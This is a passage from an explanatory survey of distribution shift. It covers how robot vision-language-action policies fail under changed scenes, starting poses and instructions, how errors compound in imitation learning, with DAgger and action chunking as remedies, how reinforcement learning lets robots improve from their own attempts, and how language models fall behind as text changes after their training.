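The version without a wrist camera did slightly better from unfamiliar starting poses, 43.7% against 37.2%. This may be because a wrist camera moves with the arm, so a new starting pose also changes its view, while the overview camera still shows the table from the usual place.

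### Moved objects and memorised positions

A policy that repeats a movement from its training demonstrations could still succeed with a new lamp, a new tablecloth or an extra jar on the table, but it would miss a target that has moved.

Fei and colleagues separated these cases by splitting the layout perturbation into two parts. In the first, they added distractors from a set of 416 objects and left the target unchanged. In the second, they moved or turned the target but made sure the instruction still picked out the same object. For example, if the instruction was to take the black bowl next to the cookie box, the target bowl stayed next to the box.

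Adding distractors reduced success only slightly for π0, π0-fast, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, but moving the target object reduced it sharply. Fei and colleagues infer that the policies had learned where the target usually was rather than what it looked like. Training on narrow data favours this kind of position cue.

Another possible explanation is that the policy recognises the object in its new place but can't produce the required reach, because it was trained on only a few reaches. The test can't distinguish a failure to reach the object from a failure to find it, and either would look like memorisation in the success rate. The difference matters less to a user, because the robot fails to pick up the bowl in both cases.

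The results for starting poses have a similar explanation. An arm that starts in a different pose has to take a different path to the same object. No policy in the test exceeded 50.3%, and π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. Some of this loss may also come from errors that grow during the task, because a policy that starts slightly off its usual path can drift further from it.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which OpenVLA controlled a real UR5e arm without any fine-tuning. The researchers tested it first in a setup that imitated the original training data as closely as they could, then in a less familiar one. The arm moved stably but in much the same way each time, and did not usefully adjust to the scene. OpenVLA was an old model by then, and even the closer setup differed from the training laboratory in many ways at once, so the result illustrates the problem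 but does not measure the effect of any single change.

### Policies that ignore instructions

Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average loss of the seven changes, and OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points. Some rewordings were quite hard, such as the one that turned "Push the plate to the front of the stove" into a request to "propel the flat surface used for holding food" towards the cooking controls. A policy that still succeeded after such a change might interpret language very well, or it might not be using the instruction.

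Fei and colleagues first removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on the tasks that involve picking out an object, and its success fell substantially only on the longest tasks, so the scene alone must have been enough to identify most tasks. This doesn't show that the policy would ignore an instruction that conflicted with the scene, because a person who had always seen soup go into the basket might also guess correctly without an instruction.

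They then gave instructions that conflicted with the trained task. A policy trained to pick up the alphabet soup in a given scene was told to pick up the tomato sauce on the same table instead. Success fell almost to zero. Recordings showed the arm still picking up the soup, so the failures did not simply reflect an inability to grasp the sauce. The same habit produces a high score when the instruction is blank.

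Not every policy tested fits the paper's broader claim that models tend to ignore instructions completely. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA's score by 49.7 points and π0's by 33.2. If these two policies had ignored the instructions, rewording would have made no difference. They apparently used the instructions but could not handle unfamiliar phrasing. A small loss under rewording is therefore a good sign only if the policy also acts differently when given a different task.

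### What varied demonstrations repair

Fei and colleagues also tested whether broader training data would help. They took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, replayed the same movements in altered scenes, and kept the replays that still succeeded. This produced more than 20,000 demonstrations with different textures, lighting, camera positions, image noise, instruction wording and distractors. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on these and compared the result with the version trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks.

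For this comparison they used a filtered benchmark of 10,030 tasks, from which they had removed those that all or most policies solved. Overall success rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Most of the gain came from a few kinds of change:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
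| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% |

The improvement for cameras is large, but the new training angles differed from the test angles by only 5°, so the result doesn't show how the policy would perform with a camera well outside the range of training angles. The earlier failure still came mainly from the data, since the same architecture could handle many viewpoints once its demonstrations included them.

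The added data contained no new starting poses and no displaced targets. Replaying a recorded movement works only when that movement is still correct. It succeeds under a green lamp or from a new camera angle, but if the bowl has moved, the recorded movement misses it. Fei and colleagues left out displaced targets because they could not automatically generate reliable demonstrations for them. Replay can therefore easily vary what the robot sees, but a person or a good planning program must produce new movements when the robot has to act differently. Success from new starting poses rose only to 30.3%, the lowest of the seven results after fine-tuning.

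A move to another room also changes several things together. Fei and colleagues measured this for OpenVLA-OFT by applying two perturbations at once, with 2,000 trials per condition. Let s₀₀ be the success rate in the unchanged scene, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates under each change alone, and s₁₁ the rate under both. If each change removed the same fraction of successes whether or not the other was present, then

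s₁₁ = (s₁₀ × s₀₁) / s₀₀

In the first table, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate is 97.1% in the unchanged scene, 85.8% under new light and 77.1% with a new layout. The formula gives 68.1% for both changes together. The paper defines its gap as a covariance, which is negative exactly when s₁₁, the success rate under both changes, is below the formula's value. The researchers found consistently negative gaps, so tests of one change at a time understate the damage that two can do together.

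### Pretraining and randomised positions

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used a different simulator to study how pretraining affects these losses. Its benchmark has 28 tasks for one or two Franka arms, from lifting a cube to putting the cap on a pen, and 19 perturbations of the images, instructions and objects. The study compared ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), a small policy trained only on the benchmark's own demonstrations, with π0.5, which had already trained on images and text from the web and on data from other robots. Both policies trained on 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task, and the researchers ran 200 trials for every combination of task and perturbation.

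Visual changes reduced ACT's success by about 29 points on average, both with one arm and with two. π0.5 lost about 8 points with one arm and 10 with two. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 lost less because of its pretraining and its larger image encoder, which has about 400 million weights, compared with 11 million in ACT's. The two policies differ in both respects, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

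π0.5 also had less success to lose. In unperturbed scenes it completed 21.2% of one-arm tasks and 12.6% of two-arm tasks, while ACT completed 29.2% and 44.5%. Morgan and colleagues excluded tasks with a starting success rate below 10% when they averaged the losses, which removes the worst of the problem. Even so, a policy that usually fails under the original lamp can't lose many points under a new one.

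Pretraining helped less when objects started in random positions and orientations. This lowered ACT's success by 21.8% with one arm and 40.9% with two, and π0.5's by 12.9% and 51.4%. These figures appear to be proportions of the original success rate, whereas the visual losses appear to be percentage points, so the two should not be compared directly. Morgan and colleagues think new positions are harder with two arms because the policy must predict more joint movements. They also used a different type of control for the two-arm tasks, which may have contributed. Changing an object's size often did not reduce success, and a bigger banana was easier to scoop up.

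The policies also differed in how they reacted to changed instructions. ACT lost less than one point when the researchers paraphrased the instruction, and little more when they deleted it or replaced it with random words, probably because it had learned to identify the task from the images. The two-arm π0.5 lost 63.6% of its original success with a paraphrase, almost as much as the 72.2% it lost with no instruction. Its success fell by 87.8% when it received the instruction for a different task, but this is partly desirable, since a robot that follows the new instruction fails the old task.

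ACT was also trained on far more samples than π0.5, which further weakens the comparison. The one-arm ACT was trained on about 33 million samples (batch size times training steps) and the one-arm π0.5 on about 2 million. The two-arm ACT was trained on about 59 million and the two-arm π0.5 on about 1 million. These totals count each sample many times, and a pretrained policy should need fewer samples. But more fine-tuning might have improved π0.5 in the unperturbed tasks, and might also have made it less robust if the data were narrow.

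Morgan and colleagues checked their simulator by training ACT on a real arm for five of the tasks. Across 35 combinations of task and condition, R² between simulated and real success rates was 0.49, so simulation accounted for about half of the variation. Agreement was better for relative losses. After they divided each success rate by the rate in the unperturbed scene, simulation and hardware differed by 12.3 points on average. The real tests covered changes in colour, light and object size, as well as a missing instruction. They did not include a moved camera, randomised object positions or π0.5, so the simulator's finding about the hardest change was not checked on hardware.

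### How newer policies do on the same tests

Scores on the filtered LIBERO-Plus benchmark have risen a good deal since 2025. *Faster-WAM* (2026) compares π0 with its successor π0.5:

| Change | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 85.0% | 96.9% |
| Background | 81.4% | 94.6% |
| Noise | 79.0% | 89.7% |
| Layout | 68.9% | 85.7% |
| Instruction | 58.8% | 85.6% |
| Starting pose | 6.0% | 77.5% |
| Camera | 13.8% | 75.4% |
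| All tasks | 53.6% | 85.7% |

Policies like π0.5 now mostly handle new lighting and surface textures, at least in simulation. They handle new layouts and wording less well, and still fail about one task in four when the camera or starting pose changes. π0 did far worse, nearly always failing from an unfamiliar starting pose, but π0.5's failure rate would still cause problems in a factory. Camera changes may be easier to fix than starting-pose changes, since Li and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance with one new demonstration per task.

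World action models, which learn to predict future images or video as well as movements, have reached slightly higher overall scores. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 98.2% in unchanged scenes, and *Flex-π* (2026) reports 88.6% overall. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), all four ways of adding such prediction improved on a policy that learned only from actions. Predicting future images helped more than making the network larger. One plausible reason is that predicting the next image requires a network to represent where objects are and how the arm moves them, whereas it can sometimes copy an action from a much cruder cue.

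Predicting the future isn't enough to make a policy robust, though. *Robust-WAM* (2026) reports that LDA-1B, a world action model without large-scale pretraining on video, fell from 90.6% on ordinary LIBERO to 45.5% on LIBERO-Plus. In *Faster-WAM*, two models built on the same pretrained video model scored about the same on ordinary LIBERO, but one was 26.8 points better under perturbation, so a high score in familiar scenes is still weak evidence of robustness. *ΔWAM*, despite its high total score, concludes that its method does not by itself solve viewpoint changes or large scene rearrangements.

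Most of these results come from teams presenting their own models after the benchmark and its seven categories became public, so developers could have chosen designs that suit those categories without training on the test scenes. Tests on real robots are a useful check. Luo and colleagues tested two policies on a real single-camera arm picking up fruit. Under new light, their baseline policy's success fell from 85% to 70% on the first step and from 90% to 70% on the second. An improved policy, which passes detailed image features to the later layers of the network, fell from 95% to 80% on the first step and from 95% to 90% on the second.

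Each task had only 20 trials, so a single trial accounts for 5 percentage points and the differences between the policies are uncertain. The baseline's performance still dropped more than the simulated results for π0.5 would suggest. New light is still a practical problem for some current policies, particularly those without a wrist camera.

### Real robots in unfamiliar rooms

In a new home, the light, furniture, objects and camera view all differ from those in the training data. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer policy from Physical Intelligence in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. In each test, the robot received three to six instructions in sequence, such as tidying objects, using furniture or cleaning up a spill. The paper reports a high overall success rate and a substantial improvement over π0.5 and π0.6.

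The approach includes training on much more varied data, such as recordings from many homes, videos of people and attempts in which a robot failed. Copying failures would normally make a policy worse, so each recording is labelled with its speed, quality and mistakes, and the policy is asked for high quality and no mistakes when it is used. It can also receive a generated image of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The image can show, for instance, how to hold a door handle, which the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify.

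Ai and colleagues also tested instructions that contradicted habits in the training data. In the recordings, robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In one test, the robot had to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. In another, it had to return food from the microwave to the fridge, although every recording of that task showed the opposite. π0.7 did significantly better than the earlier policies on both tests. This is good evidence that a vision-language-action model can learn to follow an instruction against a strong visual habit, which OpenVLA-OFT could not do with the tomato sauce.

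The evidence comes from the policy's developers, who acknowledge that such broad training data makes it hard to say how new a test instruction is. An unseen kitchen may contain mostly familiar appliances, and the tests covered few rooms. An earlier comparison by Physical Intelligence does isolate the effect of training in many places. When the company left out the data from robots in many other homes, π0.5's rate of following in-distribution instructions fell from 86% to 66%. Leaving out the web data did not change that rate.

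*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports progress on a different kind of novelty, unfamiliar verbs and movements. Its policy, DreamZero, generalised to these more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models, again in the developers' own comparison.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, gave less favourable results. It tested robots at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks, food courts and factories, between 17 September and 28 October 2026. At each site an evaluator made up a task from the objects at hand and ran two systems on it, one after the other, without knowing which was which. The test covered five vision-language-action models, including π0.5, and three general-purpose AI models that could control the robot. The policies had trained on data from the same type of robot but received no demonstrations of the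 task.

Over 5,699 comparisons, no system completed more than 13% of its tasks in any of six categories, such as picking and placing, opening and closing, or using tools. Difficulty explains some of this, since success was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty and 0.4% on those they rated 9 or 10. But even the 30.7% on the easiest tasks is well below what the same kind of policy achieves on simulated tasks it was trained on.

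Robot training also gave the specialised policies little advantage in these places. In 901 comparisons between a general-purpose model and a vision-language-action model, the general-purpose model got further in 394 and the specialised one in 265, with the rest tied. On average, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were ahead of the specialised models, while Grok 4.7 was behind.

In a separate part of the study, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the policies on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded with the same robot and in the same place as the later tests. π0.5 then succeeded in 84.0% of trials on a Franka arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. These tasks were fixed rather than invented on the spot by evaluators, so the increase from 13% reflects both easier tasks and a smaller shift. Even after this training, none of the policies completed any task on a humanoid robot.

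Most of these robots still need training data from a new room to work reliably in it. Collecting that data takes 100 demonstrations per task and restores the match between training and use that the standard recipe assumes, but only until the room changes again. The test did not include π0.7, whose results in unfamiliar kitchens still lack a comparison on this scale.

Strong performance without local data also does not predict which policy will benefit most from that data. MolmoAct2 had the highest estimated score of the five vision-language-action models in all six categories at the unfamiliar sites, but after fine-tuning on the Franka tasks it averaged 54.4%, about 30 points behind π0.5.

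## How a robot's own errors carry it outside its training data

In the tests described so far, experimenters changed the lamp, the camera or the bowl's position. A robot can also get into unfamiliar situations by itself, because each movement changes what its cameras record next. If a robot arm reaches a centimetre too far to the left, it has to choose its next movement from an image that no correct reach would have produced. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't change which photograph it receives next.

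### How a small error grows

Suppose an operator records 100 demonstrations of picking up a cup, and lowers the gripper cleanly over the rim every time. In use, the cup stands slightly to one side of its usual place. The policy, trained on these demonstrations by behaviour cloning, adjusts for most of the difference but not all of it, so the gripper catches the rim and tips the cup over. None of the demonstrations shows a tipped cup, so the policy's next movement is more likely to be wrong than the last one, and may push the cup out of reach.

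A robot's errors can lead it into situations its training data barely covers, where it makes more errors. Researchers call this compounding error. It is mostly covariate shift, since the right movement for an image of a tipped cup hasn't changed, but such images were very rare in training. The shift would occur even if the room stayed the same, because the training images come from states the operator's movements led to, while the policy's own movements determine what it sees later. A very skilled operator can make the problem worse, because demonstrations with few mistakes contain few recoveries for the policy to copy.

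*Habilis-β* (2026), which presents a robot policy meant for long runs, found that models trained on separate recordings could do well in single trials but deteriorate rapidly when they had to repeat the task. A single trial starts from a carefully prepared scene, but each repetition starts wherever the last one left the arm and the objects, so errors can carry over from one repetition to the next. The paper instead trained its policy on recordings of whole cycles, which encourages the policy to learn how to recover.

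### Why the cost can grow with the square of task length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Divide a task into T steps and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the policy's average error rate on states from the expert's demonstrations, which is what a held-out split measures. The argument in outline is:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert. Its chance of making that first mistake at a given step is therefore no higher than its error rate on the demonstrations at that step.
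2. Adding these chances over all the steps, the probability of any mistake is at most Tε.
3. In the worst case, the policy never recovers, and the mistake adds a cost of up to 1 at each of the remaining steps. There are at most T of them.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

A policy with an error rate of 0.001 per step would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step run if its mistakes had no effect on later steps. If mistakes compound, the upper bound on that average is 10.

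The bound is a little pessimistic, because a mistake at step 60 can't affect the first 59 steps, but quadratic growth can happen. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. For an error rate of 0.001, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the expected number of mistakes.

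These averages combine many perfect runs with a few very bad ones. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, about 90% of 100-step runs contain no mistakes. At 1% per step, only 13% of 200-step runs are free of mistakes, if the mistakes are independent. Some robots receive 50 commands a second, so 200 steps can pass in four seconds. Most robot arms succeed more often than this because many errors are harmless or easy to correct, and the theory has to account for when they are.

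### DAgger: labelling the states the policy reaches

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track with no barriers. The kart kept falling off no matter how many laps the human expert drove, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to get back to the middle of the road.

Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

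1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. That policy performs the task itself, mistakes included, while the system records the states it reaches.
3. For each of those states, the expert supplies the action they would have taken.
4. The developer adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The cycle repeats from the second step, and the developer keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

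After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the copied policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so no demonstration showed Mario pressed against one. DAgger collected those states, and the policy eventually learned to get free.

The guarantee changes because DAgger measures the error rate ε on states that the policy itself visits. Suppose the policy acts for some number of steps and the expert then takes over. Letting the policy act for one more step before the handover adds cost only if its action at that step is wrong. If one wrong action adds at most u when the expert does the rest, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, which grows in proportion to T if u stays fixed. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 5, the bound in the earlier example falls from 10 to 0.5.

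That depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the robot drops a glass, even an expert can't finish the task, so u may be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again. The ε here may also be larger than the original ε, because a single policy has to act correctly in many more kinds of state.

The method also needs many labels. The kart needed about 1,000 per round, or 20,000 over 20 rounds, and the Mario experiment used 5,000 per round. Mario's expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so its labels needed no human work. Nobody has such a program for folding shirts, so a person would have to judge the right movement for thousands of images without controlling the arm. In the theory, the number of rounds also grows at least roughly in proportion to task length.

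Robot laboratories therefore often use a variant in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. This costs less, and the operator demonstrates how to recover from mistakes the policy actually makes, but the policy still has to make those mistakes on a physical robot first.

### When copying is enough

Later theory makes plain behaviour cloning look better for some tasks. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that longer tasks may not hurt performance at all if training minimises the log loss, the usual loss for predicting text (recounted in Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*).

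A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose the actions are discrete, like chess moves, and the expert always makes the same move in the same position. The learner has a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert's, and rejects any candidate that contradicts a demonstration. Consider a bad candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in 1% of runs. The probability that it matches one random demonstration is 0.99, and the probability that it matches 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of steps in a run, so with enough demonstrations to eliminate all the bad candidates, the chance of leaving the expert's path during a run is small, whether the run has 10 steps or 10,000.

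This is consistent with the quadratic bound, T²ε, which applies for a given error rate per step, ε. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, so the same number of demonstrations can produce a lower ε. Suppose the policy departs from the expert in 1% of runs of T steps, and each of those runs contains one mistake on the expert's states. Then ε is about 0.01/T and T²ε is about 0.01 × T, which is the loss from failing at every step in 1% of runs. The proportion of tasks failed is 1% at any length.

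The argument fits text better than robot arms because it requires the policy to reproduce the expert's action exactly, and a robot's action is usually a set of real numbers, such as joint angles. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that with more examples a learner can estimate a smooth function more closely, but will still almost never match it exactly. An arm policy will therefore almost always be off by a fraction of a millimetre, and the task's success depends on whether the arm and the policy together shrink or amplify that error.

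### Why continuous actions can make compounding worse

An example with a single number shows what can go wrong. Let x be the gripper's distance from the demonstrated path, in millimetres. The arm's motor controller halves this distance at every step, and the policy adds a correction u:

next x = 0.5x + u

In every demonstration the gripper is on the path, so its deviation x is 0 and the correct action u is 0. A policy that sets u = k × x therefore fits the demonstrations perfectly for any value of k, and training error can't be used to tell these policies apart. If k is −0.3, a deviation shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. If k is 0.55, it grows by 5% per step, even though the arm would be steady if the policy did nothing. A deviation of 10 mm then becomes 15 mm after 8 steps and 1.3 metres after 100.

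Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such problems exist even under favourable conditions. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially whether the system is left alone or controlled by the expert. Yet for some of these problems, the error in use of every learner restricted to simple policies is at least the achievable training error multiplied by a constant and by 1.05ᴴ, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

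The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which one it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but a poor imitation of either expert. In a simulation of such a system, sending random commands and sending none both eventually did better than every learned policy the researchers tried.

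This worst-case result concerns specially constructed systems, so it doesn't imply that an ordinary arm's errors grow by 5% per step. It does rule out a general guarantee against exponential error growth for simple policies trained only on recorded demonstrations, whatever the training algorithm. Here, a simple policy responds smoothly to the current state alone, with either no randomness or the same amount in every state. The researchers show that their construction no longer works if any of these restrictions is relaxed. Ordinary behaviour cloning also works if the expert data is varied enough. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

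### Predicting actions in chunks

Many robot policies now predict a sequence of movements from each image and carry out several of them before using a new image. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced this technique, called action chunking, in the ACT policy, partly because errors compound in precise tasks like threading a cable tie. Using new images less often could also make errors worse.

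In the one-number example, planning several corrections at once leaves a smaller error. The bad policy, with k = 0.55, measures a deviation of 10 mm and plans eight corrections. Suppose it assumes the deviation will halve at each step, so that each planned correction is half the previous one, starting with 5.5 mm and then 2.75 mm. The first correction pushes the gripper slightly further out, to 10.5 mm. The later corrections shrink while the motor controller keeps halving the deviation, and after eight steps only 0.4 mm remains. The policy that measured the deviation at every step had reached 15 mm by then, because it kept responding to its own error with another push in the wrong direction.

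*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. If the system is stable by itself and the chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The required chunks are fairly short. Predicting many movements but carrying out only the first before looking again does not give this protection. Consistent with the theory, in tests on a simulated tool-hanging task, predicting more movements had little effect, while carrying out slightly more of them between looks greatly raised the success rate.

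Evidence from full robot policies is harder to interpret. OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts actions in chunks, did much better than OpenVLA in unchanged LIBERO scenes, but *Vision-Language-Action Models* lists chunking as one of four differences between them.

The stability condition holds when the policy commands positions and a fast motor controller moves the arm to them. It may fail for a policy that controls forces directly, or for a robot that has to balance. Zhang and colleagues call chunking "not a silver bullet" for this reason. A chunk also delays the robot's response to outside changes. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 50 commands lasts one second. If somebody moves the cup in that time, the arm continues to the cup's old position.

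For unstable systems, the same paper recommends adding noise while the expert demonstrates. A small random push disturbs each movement, the expert corrects for it, and the recording keeps the action the expert intended, without the noise. The dataset then contains recoveries from small deviations. Some recordings should stay free of noise because the pushes also shift the path the policy learns. Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one round of data collection. It matched more elaborate methods with repeated data collection on one simulated running robot and could beat them on another, where poor runs by DAgger's early policies hurt its results. But it can only cover deviations near the expert's path, so it would not have taught the cup policy what to do with a cup on its side.

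### Robots that learn from their own attempts

A policy that only copies people is also limited by how well they perform the task. Reinforcement learning can in principle exceed that limit, because it scores the robot's own attempts by their results. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, using a method called RECAP.

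The policy first learns a task from demonstrations. It then attempts the task many times on real robots, with an operator taking over in some attempts to correct mistakes. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these marks to estimate how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. Changes in this estimate can be used to judge individual actions within an attempt. If the network estimates 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later estimates 200, the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first estimate. If the second estimate is 320 instead, the robot has fallen 70 steps behind.

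Each action in the dataset is labelled positive or negative according to this comparison, except that the operator's corrections always count as positive. The policy trains on all the data, including failures, with the label as an extra input. In use, it is given the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went better than expected. Amin and colleagues also tried two other reinforcement-learning methods on the same data, but robots trained with either one folded far fewer shirts per hour.

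Failures fell by about half on the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and successful completions per hour more than doubled. The final policy succeeded in over 90% of trials on every task except varied laundry. The success rate for folding T-shirts and shorts passed 90% after one round of 300 attempts without human corrections, and a second round mainly made the folding faster. Box assembly took more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones in each of two rounds. Its hourly output fell after the first round before doubling.

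The clearest test of whether practice removes a particular mistake used a single orange T-shirt. The researchers laid it flat in a position from which the original policy often folded it incorrectly, with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the policy folded it correctly 97% of the time. That is a lot of practice for one shirt in one starting position, but more clean demonstrations might never fix this kind of error.

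*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports success on a real robot before and after reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change:

| Task | Before | After | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 22.0% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| Duck | 95.0% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| Push-T | 23.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% |
| Cup | 33.3% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Average | 43.4% | 75.1% | 61.4% |

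The starting policy was weaker than π0.5 on three of the four tasks, so much of the 31.7-point gain only closed that gap. The improved policy still finished 13.7 points ahead of π0.5 on average. This comparison and the RECAP results come from the methods' own developers, and neither measures how the improved policy performs when the light or the camera changes.

RECAP trains its policy in rounds. In each round, the team collects a batch of attempts, retrains the policy and puts the new version on the robot. Retraining starts from the original pretrained weights and uses all the data collected for the task, because this helped to avoid drift over repeated rounds. The weights stay fixed while the robot is in use, including during a demonstration in which it made espresso for 13 hours straight. The team chose to update in batches for convenience and describes updating during operation as future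 work.

Each round also needs people to judge the attempts, correct some of them and put the objects back, which customers are unlikely to do in their own kitchens. The policy mostly tries small random variations of what it already does, so it is unlikely to discover a very different way of folding a shirt. If an office replaces its espresso machine, the team may have to run another round with the new one.

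Some developers are trying to make robots learn during deployment. *VLRLA* (2026) proposes to do this with in-context reinforcement learning, in which a network generally adapts by taking a record of its earlier attempts as input, while its weights stay the same. Such a robot could improve from one attempt to the next, but it would keep the improvement only as long as it had the record.

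## How language models fall behind as text changes

A language model can fall behind as people elect new governments, amend laws and move on to other topics after its training cutoff. This can happen even if nobody uses the model, whereas a robot causes part of its own distribution shift by moving.

### The cost of missing two years of text

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), an influential early study from DeepMind, trained a language model with 287 million weights on documents up to September 2017, then tested it on documents from 2018 and 2019. It compared this model with a control model of the same design, trained on the same amount of text, including other documents from those two years. Both models predicted the same test documents, so a month of unusually long articles would affect both. The table gives their perplexities, where lower is better.

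| Text | Control model | Stale model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| A larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap widened over the two years for all three kinds of text. Its size also depends on how much recent text the control model was trained on, so the 16% figure is not a general rate at which news models become outdated. In the larger news collection, 34.8% of the control's training documents came from the test period, compared with 6.3% in the smaller one.

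Lazaridou and colleagues then trained a stale model that was 60% larger. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but the gap grew about as fast as before, and by late 2019 the smaller model trained on recent text had lower perplexity. A larger network can learn more from its training text, but it can't learn the name of a minister appointed after that text was written.

The experiment compared only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, so it doesn't establish that models of every size become outdated equally fast. But later evidence doesn't suggest that scale has solved the problem. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) reports that newer models tested on a benchmark called FreshBench were more capable but often declined faster on tasks about the future.

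### Excess loss by year

Thomas and colleagues measured drift in three large collections of web text used for pretraining, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. Documents became longer and easier to compress. The mix of subjects and parts of speech moved further from that of 2013 almost every year, as did the average embedding, a list of numbers that represents a document's meaning. Over the whole period, the text in one collection changed about as much as two of the collections differed from each other in 2013.

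Some of this drift comes from how the pages were gathered. The sharpest yearly change was in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, expanded its coverage. The number of websites doubled in one collection and roughly tripled in the others. The estimated share of machine-written text rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but most of the other trends had begun years earlier.

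To find out whether the drift affects models, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model with 411 million weights on each year of each collection, using about 8.2 billion tokens every time. They then tested the models on the other years. Let L(s, t) be the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. The excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The subtraction is needed because text from some years is easier to predict. Suppose the 2015 model has a loss of 3.10 on text from 2020 and the 2020 model has a loss of 3.00 on the same text, so the excess loss is 0.10. Since perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, the older model's perplexity is about 10.5% higher (e^0.10 ≈ 1.105). By the same conversion, the 16% perplexity gap in *Mind the Gap* is an excess loss of about 0.15 per word, although that paper's control model had trained on many years of text.

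Excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test data. It was also higher on text from after the training year than on text from before it, so a 2015 model would typically do worse on 2020 text than a 2020 model would on 2015 text. One likely reason is that pages from 2020 still discuss the events of 2015. Each page's year is when Common Crawl collected it, and a page collected in 2020 may be much older. The measured excess loss is therefore probably smaller than it would be if pages were dated by when they were written.

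Old text can also make a model slightly worse at predicting text from the near future. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all the web text up to a given year with models trained on only the last five years of it. The models trained on recent text usually had lower perplexity on the next year's web pages and medical abstracts, but not clearly so on abstracts from the arXiv preprint server. They also fine-tuned a model to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. With the number of examples held fixed, using only the latest year's examples raised accuracy on the following year by an average of 2.63 percentage points. They don't recommend discarding older text, which may still help a model retain what it has learned.

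### Scores that improve on newer questions

A fixed model can score worse or better on newer text, depending on the test. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without search or other tools. In one task, the model read a paragraph from a scientific paper with its citations hidden and chose the missing papers from a list. The test set covered papers from 2012 to 2025, and accuracy declined on the more recent ones. On StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, both versions did better on more recent articles.

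The StreamingQA articles end in 2020 and GPT-5.6 came out in 2026, so the result doesn't show that the model does better on text written after its training. The model may have done better on later news because more web pages covered those events, although the study didn't test this.

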